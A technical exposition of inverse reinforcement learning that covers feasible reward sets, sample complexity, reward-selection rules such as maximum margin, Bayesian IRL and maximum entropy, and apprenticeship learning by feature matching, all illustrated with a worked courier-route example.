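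The courier's routes show how much $\varepsilon$ matters. Since $m = 1 - t$, the three costs are:

- Route A: $10t$
- Route B: $6t + 2(1-t) = 4t + 2$
- Route C: $12t + 3(1-t) = 9t + 3$

If a courier who always takes A is optimal, A must cost no more than B, so $10t \le 4t + 2$, or $t \le 1/3$. Comparing A with C adds no constraint because C always costs more than B. The courier therefore minds a unit of mud at least as much as two extra minutes. If the courier is only near-optimal, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, A may cost up to 0.5 more than B. Then $10t \le 4t + 2.5$, so $t \le 5/12$, and the courier may mind a unit of mud only as much as 1.4 extra minutes. At $\varepsilon = 4$, any value of $t$ fits, so the courier's behaviour doesn't narrow down the weights.

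A weaker assumption generally admits more rewards, since any reward that satisfies a strict bound also satisfies a looser one. The larger set is more likely to contain the true reward. The courier from earlier, for example, might take B out of habit although $t$ is really 0.25. A learner that assumes exact optimality concludes that $t \ge 1/3$, which excludes the true value. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it concludes only that $t \ge 1/4$, which the true value just satisfies.

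Occasional slips cause even more trouble under the assumption of exact optimality. If the courier takes A on 88% of trips and B on 12%, both routes must be optimal, which is possible only when $t = 1/3$, so the learner infers a single wrong weight. If the courier takes C even once, no weights fit, because C is both slower and muddier than B. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the 88/12 split is consistent with any $t$ from 0.25 to about 0.345.

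Assuming that the expert's gap is also at least some positive number $L$ makes the set smaller but harder to describe. Suppose that the courier splits trips evenly between A and B, and the learner knows that the average loss is between 0.25 and 0.5. Then $t$ is either between 1/6 and 1/4 or between 5/12 and 1/2. The learner knows that the courier takes a worse route half the time, but not which route is worse. The average of two fitting rewards may no longer fit, so a single linear program can't describe the set.

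### How much data the set requires

In practice, the learner has to estimate the expert's policy and the dynamics from samples. According to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), the 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues was the first to analyse how many samples this takes. They showed that for every reward in the true set, the estimated set contains a reward $\hat r$ whose error at each state and action is at most

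$$\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\pi_E(a|s)=0,\ \hat\pi_E(a|s)>0\big] \;+\; \gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'} \big(p(s'|s,a) - \hat p(s'|s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|$$

where hats mark the learner's estimates. The first part is an error about the expert, and arises only if the learner believes that the expert takes an action it never takes. The second part is an error about where the action leads. To ensure that every reward in the estimated set is also close to one in the true set, the learner must find every action the expert takes in each state. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, one look at each state is enough.

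Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples any method needs in the worst case. Their learner can query any state, and sees where a chosen action leads and what the expert would do there. The problem has $S$ states, $A$ actions and a horizon of $H$ steps, and the learner wants both sets to match to within $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$. The number of queries is at least of order

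$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\alpha^2}\Big(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. When the number of states is large, multiplying it by ten multiplies the number of queries required by about a hundred.

This analysis allows the reward to depend on the action and the time step. Restricting it to depend only on the state, as Ng and Russell did, can make the set extremely sensitive to small errors. Suppose one ferry lands at the north pier 51% of the time and another lands there 50% of the time, and both otherwise land at the south pier. A courier who picks the first ferry must like the north pier at least as much as the south. If the learner estimates the 51% as 49%, it concludes the opposite. When rewards may depend on the action, a small bonus for taking the first ferry offsets the error, so the set barely changes.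 Metelli and colleagues construct similar examples for rewards that can't change over time, and for rewards that must separate the expert's actions from all others by a fixed margin.

A town may have thousands of junctions, and a helicopter has infinitely many states, so needing a number of samples that grows with $S^2$ is a serious problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this by assuming structure. In a linear MDP, both the dynamics and the rewards are linear in $d$ known features, and the number of samples needed to find a good policy depends on $d$ instead of $S$. Lazzati and colleagues prove in *Reward Compatibility* that, even in a linear MDP, estimating the feasible set can still take at least as many expert queries as there are states, whether the expert is optimal or has a suboptimality gap in a known range.

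Their proof uses a problem with a single decision and two actions. The first action has the same reward $\theta$ in every state, where $\theta$ is between −1 and 1, and the second always has reward 0, so the learner only has to find $\theta$. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 makes it optimal. If the expert takes the second action in just one state and the first everywhere else, both actions must be optimal, so the set of rewards that fit shrinks from that interval to the single point $\theta = 0$. A learner that asks about fewer than all $S$ states could miss the one where the expert behaves differently.

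The linear structure doesn't help here because it restricts the dynamics and the reward but not the expert's policy. If the learner already knows what the expert does in every state, Lazzati and colleagues have an algorithm whose sample complexity doesn't depend on $S$.

In the same example, the odd state matters much less if the expert is only near-optimal. With 1,000 equally likely states and a gap of at most 0.5, $\theta$ can range from −0.5 to 1 for the first expert and from −0.5005 to 1 for the expert with one odd state. The theorem still applies because it concerns methods that must work at any accuracy, but a learner that needs $\theta$ only to within 0.01 doesn't need to look for the odd state in this example. The odd state matters more in the optimal case mostly because one slightly bad choice is enough to rule out a reward.

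### Grading rewards by the expert's gap

Lazzati and colleagues propose grading rewards instead of sorting them into possible and impossible ones. A reward's grade is the suboptimality gap that the expert would have if that reward were the true one. Lower grades are better, and the rewards with a grade of zero form the feasible set for an optimal expert. If the expert's gap is expected to lie between $L$ and $U$, the grade is instead the distance from the gap under the reward to that range.

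In the earlier example of the person who picks the muffin, three possible rewards get these grades:

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three rewards, but the second gets a different grade from the other two. A learner acting on the first reward would eat the cake, while one acting on the third would eat the soup. Lazzati and colleagues deliberately give these two rewards the same grade, because the choice of a muffin doesn't show whether the person prefers cake or soup.

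The rewards with a grade of at most $\Delta$ form exactly the feasible set of a $\Delta$-optimal expert, but the tolerance can now allow for errors in the data as well as mistakes by the expert. Because the grade is a gap, it depends on the scale of the reward, and a reward of zero everywhere gets a grade of zero, the best possible. So grading makes the set easier to estimate but doesn't reduce reward ambiguity.

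Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, computes the grade of one reward at a time:

1. The learner explores the environment without any reward in mind, until it knows the dynamics well enough to plan for whatever reward comes later.
2. For a candidate reward, it adds up the reward along each recorded expert trajectory and takes the average, which estimates the expert's return.
3. It uses what it learned while exploring to estimate the best achievable return under the same reward.
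4. It subtracts the expert's return from the best return and accepts the candidate if the result is below a threshold.

If each return is accurate to within $\alpha/2$, the grade is accurate to within $\alpha$, so only rewards whose true grade is within $\alpha$ of the threshold can be misclassified. The designer can lower the threshold by $\alpha$ to avoid accepting bad rewards, or raise it by $\alpha$ to avoid rejecting good ones.

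This procedure needs the expert's average return but not its action in every state. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, the expert's one odd choice changes the grade of any reward by at most 0.001, so failing to observe it has little effect.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the following bounds on the number of trajectories, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Setting | Expert trajectories | Exploration trajectories |
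|---|---|---|
| Small MDP, any reward | $\frac{H^3SA}{\alpha^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\alpha^2}\big(S+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\big)$ |
| Small MDP, short list of $N$ rewards | $\frac{H^2}{\alpha^2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$ | $\frac{H^3SA}{\alpha^2}\,N\log\frac{N}{\delta}$ |
| Linear MDP, any linear reward | $\frac{H^3d}{\alpha^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ | $\frac{H^5d}{\alpha^2}\big(d+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\big)$ |

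The bounds are the same for optimal and suboptimal experts, because when a gap changes, its distance to a fixed range changes by at most the same amount. In the linear case, the bounds don't depend on the number of states at all. For a short list of candidate rewards, the number of expert trajectories needed doesn't depend on the number of states either, but the amount of exploration needed still does.

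The bounds are worst cases, and they grow quickly with the horizon. For a linear MDP with 100 steps and ten features, where returns range from −100 to 100 and grades must be accurate to within 10, the exploration bound is over ten billion trajectories, even before including the omitted factors. The bound shows that the number of states is not a fundamental obstacle, but a designer couldn't use it to plan an experiment.

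CATY-IRL also has to be able to explore, but often a learner has only old recordings, perhaps because exploring with a real car or helicopter would be dangerous. Suppose that every recorded trip leaves the depot by the main road, and nobody has ever taken the footpath, which leads either to a quiet lane or back to the main road. Under a reward of 1 for being on the lane and 0 on the main road, the courier's gap is 1 if the footpath leads to the lane and 0 if it doesn't. No number of recordings of the main road can show where the footpath leads. Lazzati and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that neither version of the grade is learnable in general from recordings alone.

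In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues respond to the same problem by estimating two sets. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit under all dynamics consistent with the recordings, and the larger one contains those that fit under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them. The reward for being on the lane belongs only to the larger set. The smaller set always contains at least the reward that gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for any others, because this reward fits wherever the footpath leads. However, a learner that maximises it will only copy the expert.

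## Choosing one reward among those that fit

A learner usually needs a single reward to plan with, but the feasible set contains many. For an exactly optimal courier who always takes route A, every $t$ from 0 to 1/3 fits, and observing more trips on route A can't narrow this range. The learner therefore has to add an assumption to choose one value. Common selection rules make quite different assumptions.

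### The largest margin

Ng and Russell prefer rewards that make the expert's choice look clear-cut. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they describe this as a natural heuristic, without claiming that it finds the true reward. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the full problem. Among the rewards that satisfy Ng and Russell's condition and lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the learner picks the one that maximises

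$$\sum_s \min_{a \ne a_1} \big[(P_{a_1} - P_a)V\big](s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|, \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$$

The first sum adds up the margins by which the expert's action beats the next-best one in each state, apart from a factor of $\gamma$. The second sum penalizes large rewards, which tends to set the reward of many states to exactly zero. The limit $R_{\max}$ is necessary because doubling a reward doubles every margin, so without the limit there might be no maximum.

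This is a linear program once the learner adds one variable per state to stand for the minimum. The designer still has to choose $\lambda$. Above some threshold, the penalty outweighs any margin and the best reward is zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues therefore search for a value just below the threshold, which gives the simplest reward that still explains some of the demonstrator's behavior.

The method was tested on a grid of 256 squares, where 10% of moves went in a random direction and the expert was optimal. The program took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two differ only by a positive scale factor and an unrelated reward scores about 0. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of squares. The other squares are presumably ties, since the constraints make the expert's policy optimal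 under the recovered reward as well.

On the courier's routes, A beats B by $2 - 6t$ and beats C by more, so the margin is largest at $t = 0$. (The penalty has no effect here because $t + m = 1$ already fixes the size of the weights.) Time then has no weight, so the inferred courier would accept an hour's detour to avoid a speck of mud. This preference comes from the assumption that the second-best route is much worse, not from anything in the trips, and real choices are often close. With $t = 0.25$, the value used earlier, the margin is 0.5 instead of 2.

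Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, compare whole routes instead of single actions, and require a larger margin over routes that differ more from the expert's. Let $L_i(y)$ measure how different route $y$ is from the $i$-th demonstration $y_i$, for example by counting the places that only $y$ passes through, and let $f(y)$ add up the features along $y$. The learner finds the weights $w$ that minimise

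$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \eta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot f(y_i) + \eta_i \;\ge\; \max_y \big[w \cdot f(y) + L_i(y)\big]$$

The slack $\eta_i$ is the amount by which demonstration $i$ misses the required margin, and $\kappa$ sets the price of missing it. Slack lets the problem have a solution even when no weights make the expert optimal. Ratliff and colleagues solve it by repeating three steps:

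1. Plan the best route under the current weights, with a bonus of $L_i$ for straying from the expert.
2. Compare the features of that route with the features of the expert's route.
3. Shift the weights towards the expert's features and away from the planned route's, and shrink them slightly.

Each round needs only a fast route planner, which suited the researchers' work on outdoor robots. In one test, which the researchers judged by eye, an example path that kept to the road led the planner to follow roads on another part of the map, while an example that stayed more out of sight led to routes that did the same.

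If B and C each count as different from A by 1, the smallest non-negative weights are 0 for time and 0.5 for mud, so $t$ is again 0. Unless $\kappa$ is very small, the answer is the same if the courier takes B on one trip in ten, because the method covers those trips with slack.

Ziebart and colleagues object that margin methods struggle when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This often happens when the expert makes mistakes or the model leaves out something the expert cares about. In their Pittsburgh taxi test, maximum-margin planning matched 75% of the distance of the drivers' routes, compared with 79% for their method and 72% for predicting the fastest route.

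### A prior over rewards

Instead of picking one reward immediately, Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior $P(R)$, which says how plausible each reward is before any observations, and update it using the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a)}}$$

Here $Q^*$ is calculated under the candidate reward $R$. The prior can express the designer's knowledge of the task. A flat prior over a range suits a designer who knows only that range. A Laplace prior, with its sharp peak at zero, suits problems where most states have negligible reward, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the range suits tasks with a few valuable goals. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir use a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, since whether a door is locked makes little difference once the player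 has the treasure.

They also prove that Ng and Russell's method finds the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy. The method's penalty on large rewards therefore amounts to assuming that most rewards are close to zero.

The posterior distribution over rewards often has several peaks, so the most probable reward can be unrepresentative. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the mean reward instead and show that planning with it minimizes expected regret. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, so its average return over the possible rewards equals its return under the mean reward.

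The mean is hard to calculate exactly, so they estimate it with a sampler called PolicyWalk:

1. Start from a random reward and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a small change to the reward.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal, and if not, repair it with a few steps of dynamic programming.
4. Move to the new reward if it is more probable, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two probabilities.
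5. Repeat many times and average the rewards visited.

Repairing the old policy takes much less computation than solving the MDP again for each proposed reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids most of the remaining work by sampling $Q$-values and calculating the reward they imply, which is easier than calculating $Q$-values from a reward. This sampler scales better than PolicyWalk and can handle continuous states.

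With a flat prior on $t$ between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 4$, the posterior mean of $t$ is about 0.18 after a single trip by A and about 0.07 after 100 trips, all by A. The mean falls because a Boltzmann-rational courier who always takes A probably has a strong preference for it. If the courier were assumed to be exactly optimal, the second trip would add no information.

### The average of the feasible set

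If the courier is exactly optimal and takes A, a flat prior makes every $t$ from 0 to 1/3 equally likely. The average is $t = 1/6$, which makes a unit of mud as bad as five minutes.

A flat prior depends on the units of measurement, so it isn't neutral. Suppose the learner recorded time in tens of minutes and again treated all pairs of weights that sum to 1 and fit the trips as equally likely. Under the average weights, a unit of mud would then be as bad as 14 minutes, although nothing about the courier has changed.

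A flat prior can also favour some behaviours over others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. For example, a flat prior on $t$ from 0 to 1 gives route B a two-thirds probability of being the best route and route A one third. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli prove that the usual flat prior, which is uniform over all rewards between −1 and 1, can have the same bias in an MDP.

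Their remedy uses the decomposition of a fitting reward into penalties and potential shaping. Instead of limiting the reward itself, they limit the size of the penalties $\zeta$ and of the state values $V$, and scale the second limit so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share of the rewards. The average then has a simple form. Positive and negative values of $V$ are equally common, so the shaping cancels out. The penalties all range from zero to the same maximum, so every action the expert avoids has the same average penalty. After rescaling, in the states the expert visits,

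$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert takes } a \text{ in } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In states the expert never visits, all actions get the same reward. For an expert who follows the maximum causal entropy model, the average is $\ln \pi_E(a|s)$, up to rescaling.

The learner can estimate this average, or centroid, from recordings alone because it doesn't depend on the dynamics. For an optimal expert, the estimate is exact once the recordings include every state the expert visits. If there are 100 such states and the rarest appears in one trip in twenty, about 150 trips are enough to include them all with 95% confidence, assuming each trip has at least as many steps as the environment has states.

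Lazzati and Metelli tried the method on a 10-by-10 grid. In one simulation, the expert moved right for a few squares and stopped. The learner then had to act in a grid where each directional action moved it the opposite way. Planning with the centroid produced a policy that repeated the expert's actions where it could. This policy closely resembled one designed to match the expert's occupancy measure, except that it gave equal importance to every state the expert had visited, however briefly. The results were similar for experts who chose actions at random according to either of the two Boltzmann formulas. The simulations didn't measure regret under a true reward.

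Without any features for the routes, the centroid gives 1 to A and 0 to both B and C, so it doesn't rank C below B even though C is slower and muddier. The value $t = 1/6$ does rank them, because it comes from averaging over weights on minutes and mud. So most of what the learner infers about the routes the courier didn't take comes from the form of the cost.

Lazzati and Metelli use their distribution over rewards as a compromise between choosing any fitting reward, which they consider too optimistic, and preparing for the worst one, which can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. They don't assume that the expert's reward was drawn at random from this distribution. The equal treatment of policies holds only in the expert's own environment and may fail in a new one.

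### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues begin with the expert's average features, such as minutes and mud per trip. Many probability distributions over routes match these averages. They choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would add a preference between routes that the averages don't require.

This choice leads directly to the exponential formula for trajectories. To maximise $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta)$ while holding the average features at the expert's value $\tilde f$, one introduces a multiplier for each feature, collected in $\theta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln P(\zeta) = \theta \cdot f_\zeta - \ln Z(\theta)$, so the multipliers are the reward weights. The same weights maximise the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

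$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \ln Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's average features minus the model's. If the model's routes cross more mud than the expert's, the learner lowers the reward for mud, and it stops once the averages match. When the dynamics are deterministic, the likelihood has no suboptimal local maxima where this procedure could get stuck.

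Listing every route through a city is impossible, so each update uses two passes over the map. The backward pass sums $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all ways of continuing from each junction, which gives the probability of each turn. The forward pass uses those probabilities to calculate how often the model's routes include each road, and therefore the routes' average features. Ziebart and colleagues fitted weights for 22 features of road segments and turns this way, on a network with over 300,000 segments.

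For a single choice, the formula is the same as the Boltzmann one. Suppose the courier takes A nine times for every B. Comparing those two routes only, the fit requires $\beta(2 - 6t) = \ln 9$, so $t$ depends on the assumed $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | $t$ | A unit of mud is as bad as | Predicted trips by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 5.7 minutes | 1 in 330 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 3.1 minutes | 1 in 69,000 |
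| 8 | 0.29 | 2.5 minutes | 1 in 3 billion |

All three fits predict that the courier takes A on about nine trips in ten, and a hundred trips without C are unsurprising under any of them. If the learner also has to estimate $\beta$, one rare mistake can change the estimate of $t$ considerably. With 89 trips by A, 10 by B and one by C, the best fit is $\beta \approx 1.5$ and $t \approx 0.10$. This $t$ is lower than any in the table, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that costly mistakes are exponentially rare.

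### How fast the estimates converge

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much data the causal version of maximum entropy needs when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how well the fitted model predicts the expert's trajectories, with zero meaning perfect prediction. Earlier error bounds for this kind of inference shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the gap in divergence between the fitted weights and the best available weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ once $n$ is large enough. Their proof doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

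If the expert follows the model and the dynamics are deterministic, the expected divergence is approximately $d/(2n)$ for large $n$. With two weights, it would be 0.01 after 100 trips and 0.001 after 1,000. At the older rate, the same tenfold reduction would require increasing the number of trips from 100 to 10,000.

The squared error in the weights also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and in the same setting Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. However, their measure of error gives little importance to mistakes that barely affect behaviour. In the courier example, raising the cost of a minute by 1 and the cost of a unit of mud by 2 adds 10 to the cost of both A and B, so the courier's choice between them stays the same. The change adds 18 to the cost of C, so only the frequency of C can reveal it, and C is very rare.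 The learner can therefore predict the courier's trips accurately long before it has a good estimate of $t$.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour express this through $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the function the learner minimises. Two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ produce identical behaviour exactly when $H(\theta - \theta') = 0$. If A and B were the only routes, the change above would satisfy this equation. With C available, no nonzero change satisfies it, so in principle enough data would determine both weights on the scale where the entropy bonus is fixed. If the features can express potential shaping, there are further changes to the weights that cannot be detected from any amount of data.

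When the dynamics are random, maximising the likelihood is harder because it can have several false solutions. A related method avoids these because it remains convex. It selects the reward under which the expert's return, including the entropy bonus, falls least short of the optimum. This method may need more data than the likelihood method, and it is still unknown whether any algorithm can be efficient in both data and computation.

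### When the expert makes the same mistake every time

All of these estimates become less reliable when the expert errs systematically. Take the earlier courier who always chooses B out of habit, although $t$ is really 0.25. The rules give very different answers for this courier and for one who always takes A:

| Rule | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum-margin planning | 0 | 1 |
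| Maximum entropy, fixed $\beta$ | 0 | 1 |
| Bayesian mean after 100 trips, flat prior, $\beta = 4$ | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Average of the feasible set, exact optimality | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The true value is 0.25 in both columns. For the habitual courier, the first three rules imply that mud doesn't matter, although a unit of it is as bad as three minutes. Averaging gives a less extreme but still poor estimate. Even with an allowed gap of 0.5, just large enough for the feasible set to include the true value, the set's average is about 0.63.

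More data doesn't help. For experts who don't follow the model, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee only that the estimate converges to the weights that best predict the behaviour. Those weights correctly predict that the courier will take B but give the wrong reason for that choice. A strong prior could in theory correct the error, but with $\beta = 4$ only an almost certain one would outweigh even ten trips by B. Assuming a lower $\beta$ weakens the evidence from each trip, but it also means learning less from an expert who does choose well.

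Milder systematic errors can be tolerable. When the simulated expert in Ramachandran and Amir's tests was short-sighted, their method still produced policies that lost less return under the true reward than those from Ng and Russell's method.

An expert may also pursue several goals in turn, as animals do in many laboratory tasks. There may then be no single reward that fits all its actions, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the margin method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They suggest splitting the recording wherever the goal changes and fitting a separate reward to each piece. In their example, a snake in a computer game chases one target at a time, and they gave the learner the times at which the target moved. With a real animal, the learner would also have to infer those times from the behaviour.

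## Performing as well as the expert without knowing the reward

As long as the routes stay the same, a learner can do as well as the courier by copying the courier's actions, which is called behavioural cloning. It can also look for a policy that earns about the same return, even if its actions differ. The learner can't calculate a return without knowing the reward, so Abbeel and Ng have it match the features from which the reward is built.

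### Matching features

The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features along its path:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

For a courier who always takes route A, they are 10 minutes and 0 units of mud. If the reward is $w \cdot \phi$, the weights come out of the sum, and the return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return under every $w$. If the feature expectations of the learner's policy $\tilde\pi$ are only close to the expert's, written $\mu_E$, then

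$$\big|J^{\tilde\pi} - J^{\pi_E}\big| = \big|w \cdot (\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E)\big| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the dot product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. The second holds if the distance between the feature expectations is at most $\varepsilon$ and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, since $w$ then has a length of at most 1. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

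The learner can estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging over recordings, without knowing $w$. Unlike a cloning algorithm, it doesn't need the expert's actions either, as long as it can see the features. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of learning to drive from a video that shows how the car moves but not what the driver does with the controls.

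A learner can match the expert's features and still behave quite differently. Suppose there is a fourth route, D, which takes 8 minutes and crosses 1 unit of mud, and the courier always takes it. A learner that tosses a coin between A and B also averages 8 minutes and 1 unit of mud. Its expected cost equals the courier's for every $t$ and $m$, although it never takes the courier's route. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, point out that apprenticeship learning differs in this way from maximum-margin planning, which aims for policies similar to the expert's.

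The coin toss works only because the cost is linear. If the courier really cares about arriving within nine minutes, route D is always on time, while the learner is late half the time. Adding a feature for lateness would fix this, but the designer has to think of including it.

The proof doesn't assume that the expert is optimal, so the learner matches a poor expert too. If the courier takes route C every day, a learner that averages 12 minutes and 3 units of mud satisfies the guarantee. The bound applies in both directions, so a learner that matches this courier's features can't do much better than the courier, and methods for improving on the expert need a different target.

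Near-optimality matters here because it makes the expert worth matching. If the expert's suboptimality gap is at most $\varepsilon_E$, then

$$J^* - J^{\tilde\pi} = \big(J^* - J^{\pi_E}\big) + \big(J^{\pi_E} - J^{\tilde\pi}\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon_E + \varepsilon$$

More recordings and more computing can reduce $\varepsilon$, but they do nothing about $\varepsilon_E$.

### The projection algorithm

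To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng's learner repeatedly guesses a reward and plans for it. They gave two versions of the algorithm, and the simpler one, the projection algorithm, works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and calculate its feature expectations. Call this point $\bar\mu$.
2. Guess the weights $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. If the length of $w$ is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
3. Find the optimal policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$ and calculate its feature expectations $\mu$.
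4. Draw a line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$, move $\bar\mu$ to the point on it closest to $\mu_E$, and go back to step 2.

The courier who takes A has $\mu_E = (10, 0)$, in minutes and mud. Suppose the learner starts with route B, so $\bar\mu = (6, 2)$. Its first guess is $(10,0) - (6,2) = (4,-2)$, a reward of 4 for every minute and a penalty of 2 for every unit of mud. The scores are:

| Guessed weights | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best route |
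|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | 40 | 20 | 42 | C |
| (0.43, −2.59) | 4.3 | −2.6 | −2.6 | A |

Route C scores highest by a narrow margin. The point closest to A on the line from B to C is about (9.57, 2.59), which corresponds to taking C on 59% of trips and B on the rest. The second guess is therefore about (0.43, −2.59), and A now scores highest by a wide margin. The next line ends at A, so the distance falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

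Both guesses reward long trips, although the courier dislikes them. The guesses are best understood as directions for moving the learner's behavior toward the courier's. Route B is quicker than A, so the learner has to spend more time on the road to match the courier, and rewarding minutes is one way to make it do so. The final weights also rate B and C equally, although C is slower and muddier, so they would be little help in choosing between the two if a flood closed A.

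The same procedure matches a courier who takes C. Starting from B, the algorithm first guesses the reward (6, 1), which rewards both time and mud. C scores highest under this reward, so the algorithm stops. The algorithm can match bad experts because it will plan for any reward, however implausible.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* that the feature expectations of all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. For the courier's three routes, this is the triangle with corners A, B and C. Each corner is the best point for some weights, and mixing corners gives every other point, so some mixture of policies matches any expert's feature expectations. Computing the point closest to the expert's directly could require listing a corner for every deterministic policy, and there are $A^S$ such policies for $A$ actions and $S$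 states. The projection algorithm avoids this by solving one planning problem per round. Zahavy and colleagues show that it is essentially a case of the Frank–Wolfe method from 1956.

With $k$ features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after at most

$$O\Big(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\Big)$$

rounds. When the learner has to estimate $\mu_E$ from recordings, the number of demonstrations that suffices to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return with probability $1-\delta$ is

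$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Neither bound depends on the number of states, because the learner estimates only $k$ averages rather than the expert's action in every state. This is a big improvement on estimating the whole feasible set.

The bounds are still pessimistic. With 15 features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and returns between −10 and 10, the formula requires about 19,000 demonstrations to come within 1 of the expert's return with 95% confidence. Even if the learner knows $\mu_E$ exactly, the bound on the number of rounds is about 11,000. Zahavy and colleagues remove the logarithmic factor from this bound. They also add "away steps", which reduce the weight on earlier policies that now pull the average in the wrong direction. The number of rounds then grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each tenfold gain in accuracy takes a fixed number of extra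 rounds, which depends on the shape of the polytope.

The algorithm often ends with a mixture of policies. To follow the mixture, the learner picks one policy at random at the start of each trip and sticks to it. Syed and colleagues show how to replace the mixture with a single policy that has the same return. If the mixture uses policy $j$ with probability $\lambda_j$, and $d_j$ is the occupancy measure of that policy, the replacement is

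$$\hat\pi(a|s) = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\, d_j(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_j \lambda_j\, d_j(s,a')}$$

A single policy can replace the mixture by taking each action in each state as often as the mixture does on average. Alternatively, a designer can look through the policies the algorithm found and choose one.

### A large grid and five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where 30% of moves went in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 regions, with one feature for each, and gave a few regions positive rewards. The expert followed the optimal policy. Given the expert's exact feature expectations, the projection version of the method came close to matching them within 30 rounds, slightly faster than the other version.

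They then varied the number of recordings and compared feature matching with three forms of cloning. Feature matching needed only a few recordings to approach the expert's return, far fewer than the cloning methods. One cloning method copied the expert in squares it had seen the expert visit and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region and never reached the expert's level, because a good route can require different moves in different parts of a region.

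This comparison makes feature matching look somewhat better than it is, because a cloning method that moves at random in unfamiliar squares is a weak baseline. Abbeel and Ng also scored their algorithm by the best policy it found, which a learner without the true reward couldn't have identified.

The second test used a driving simulator in which the learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers inspected the resulting policies and selected one for each style.

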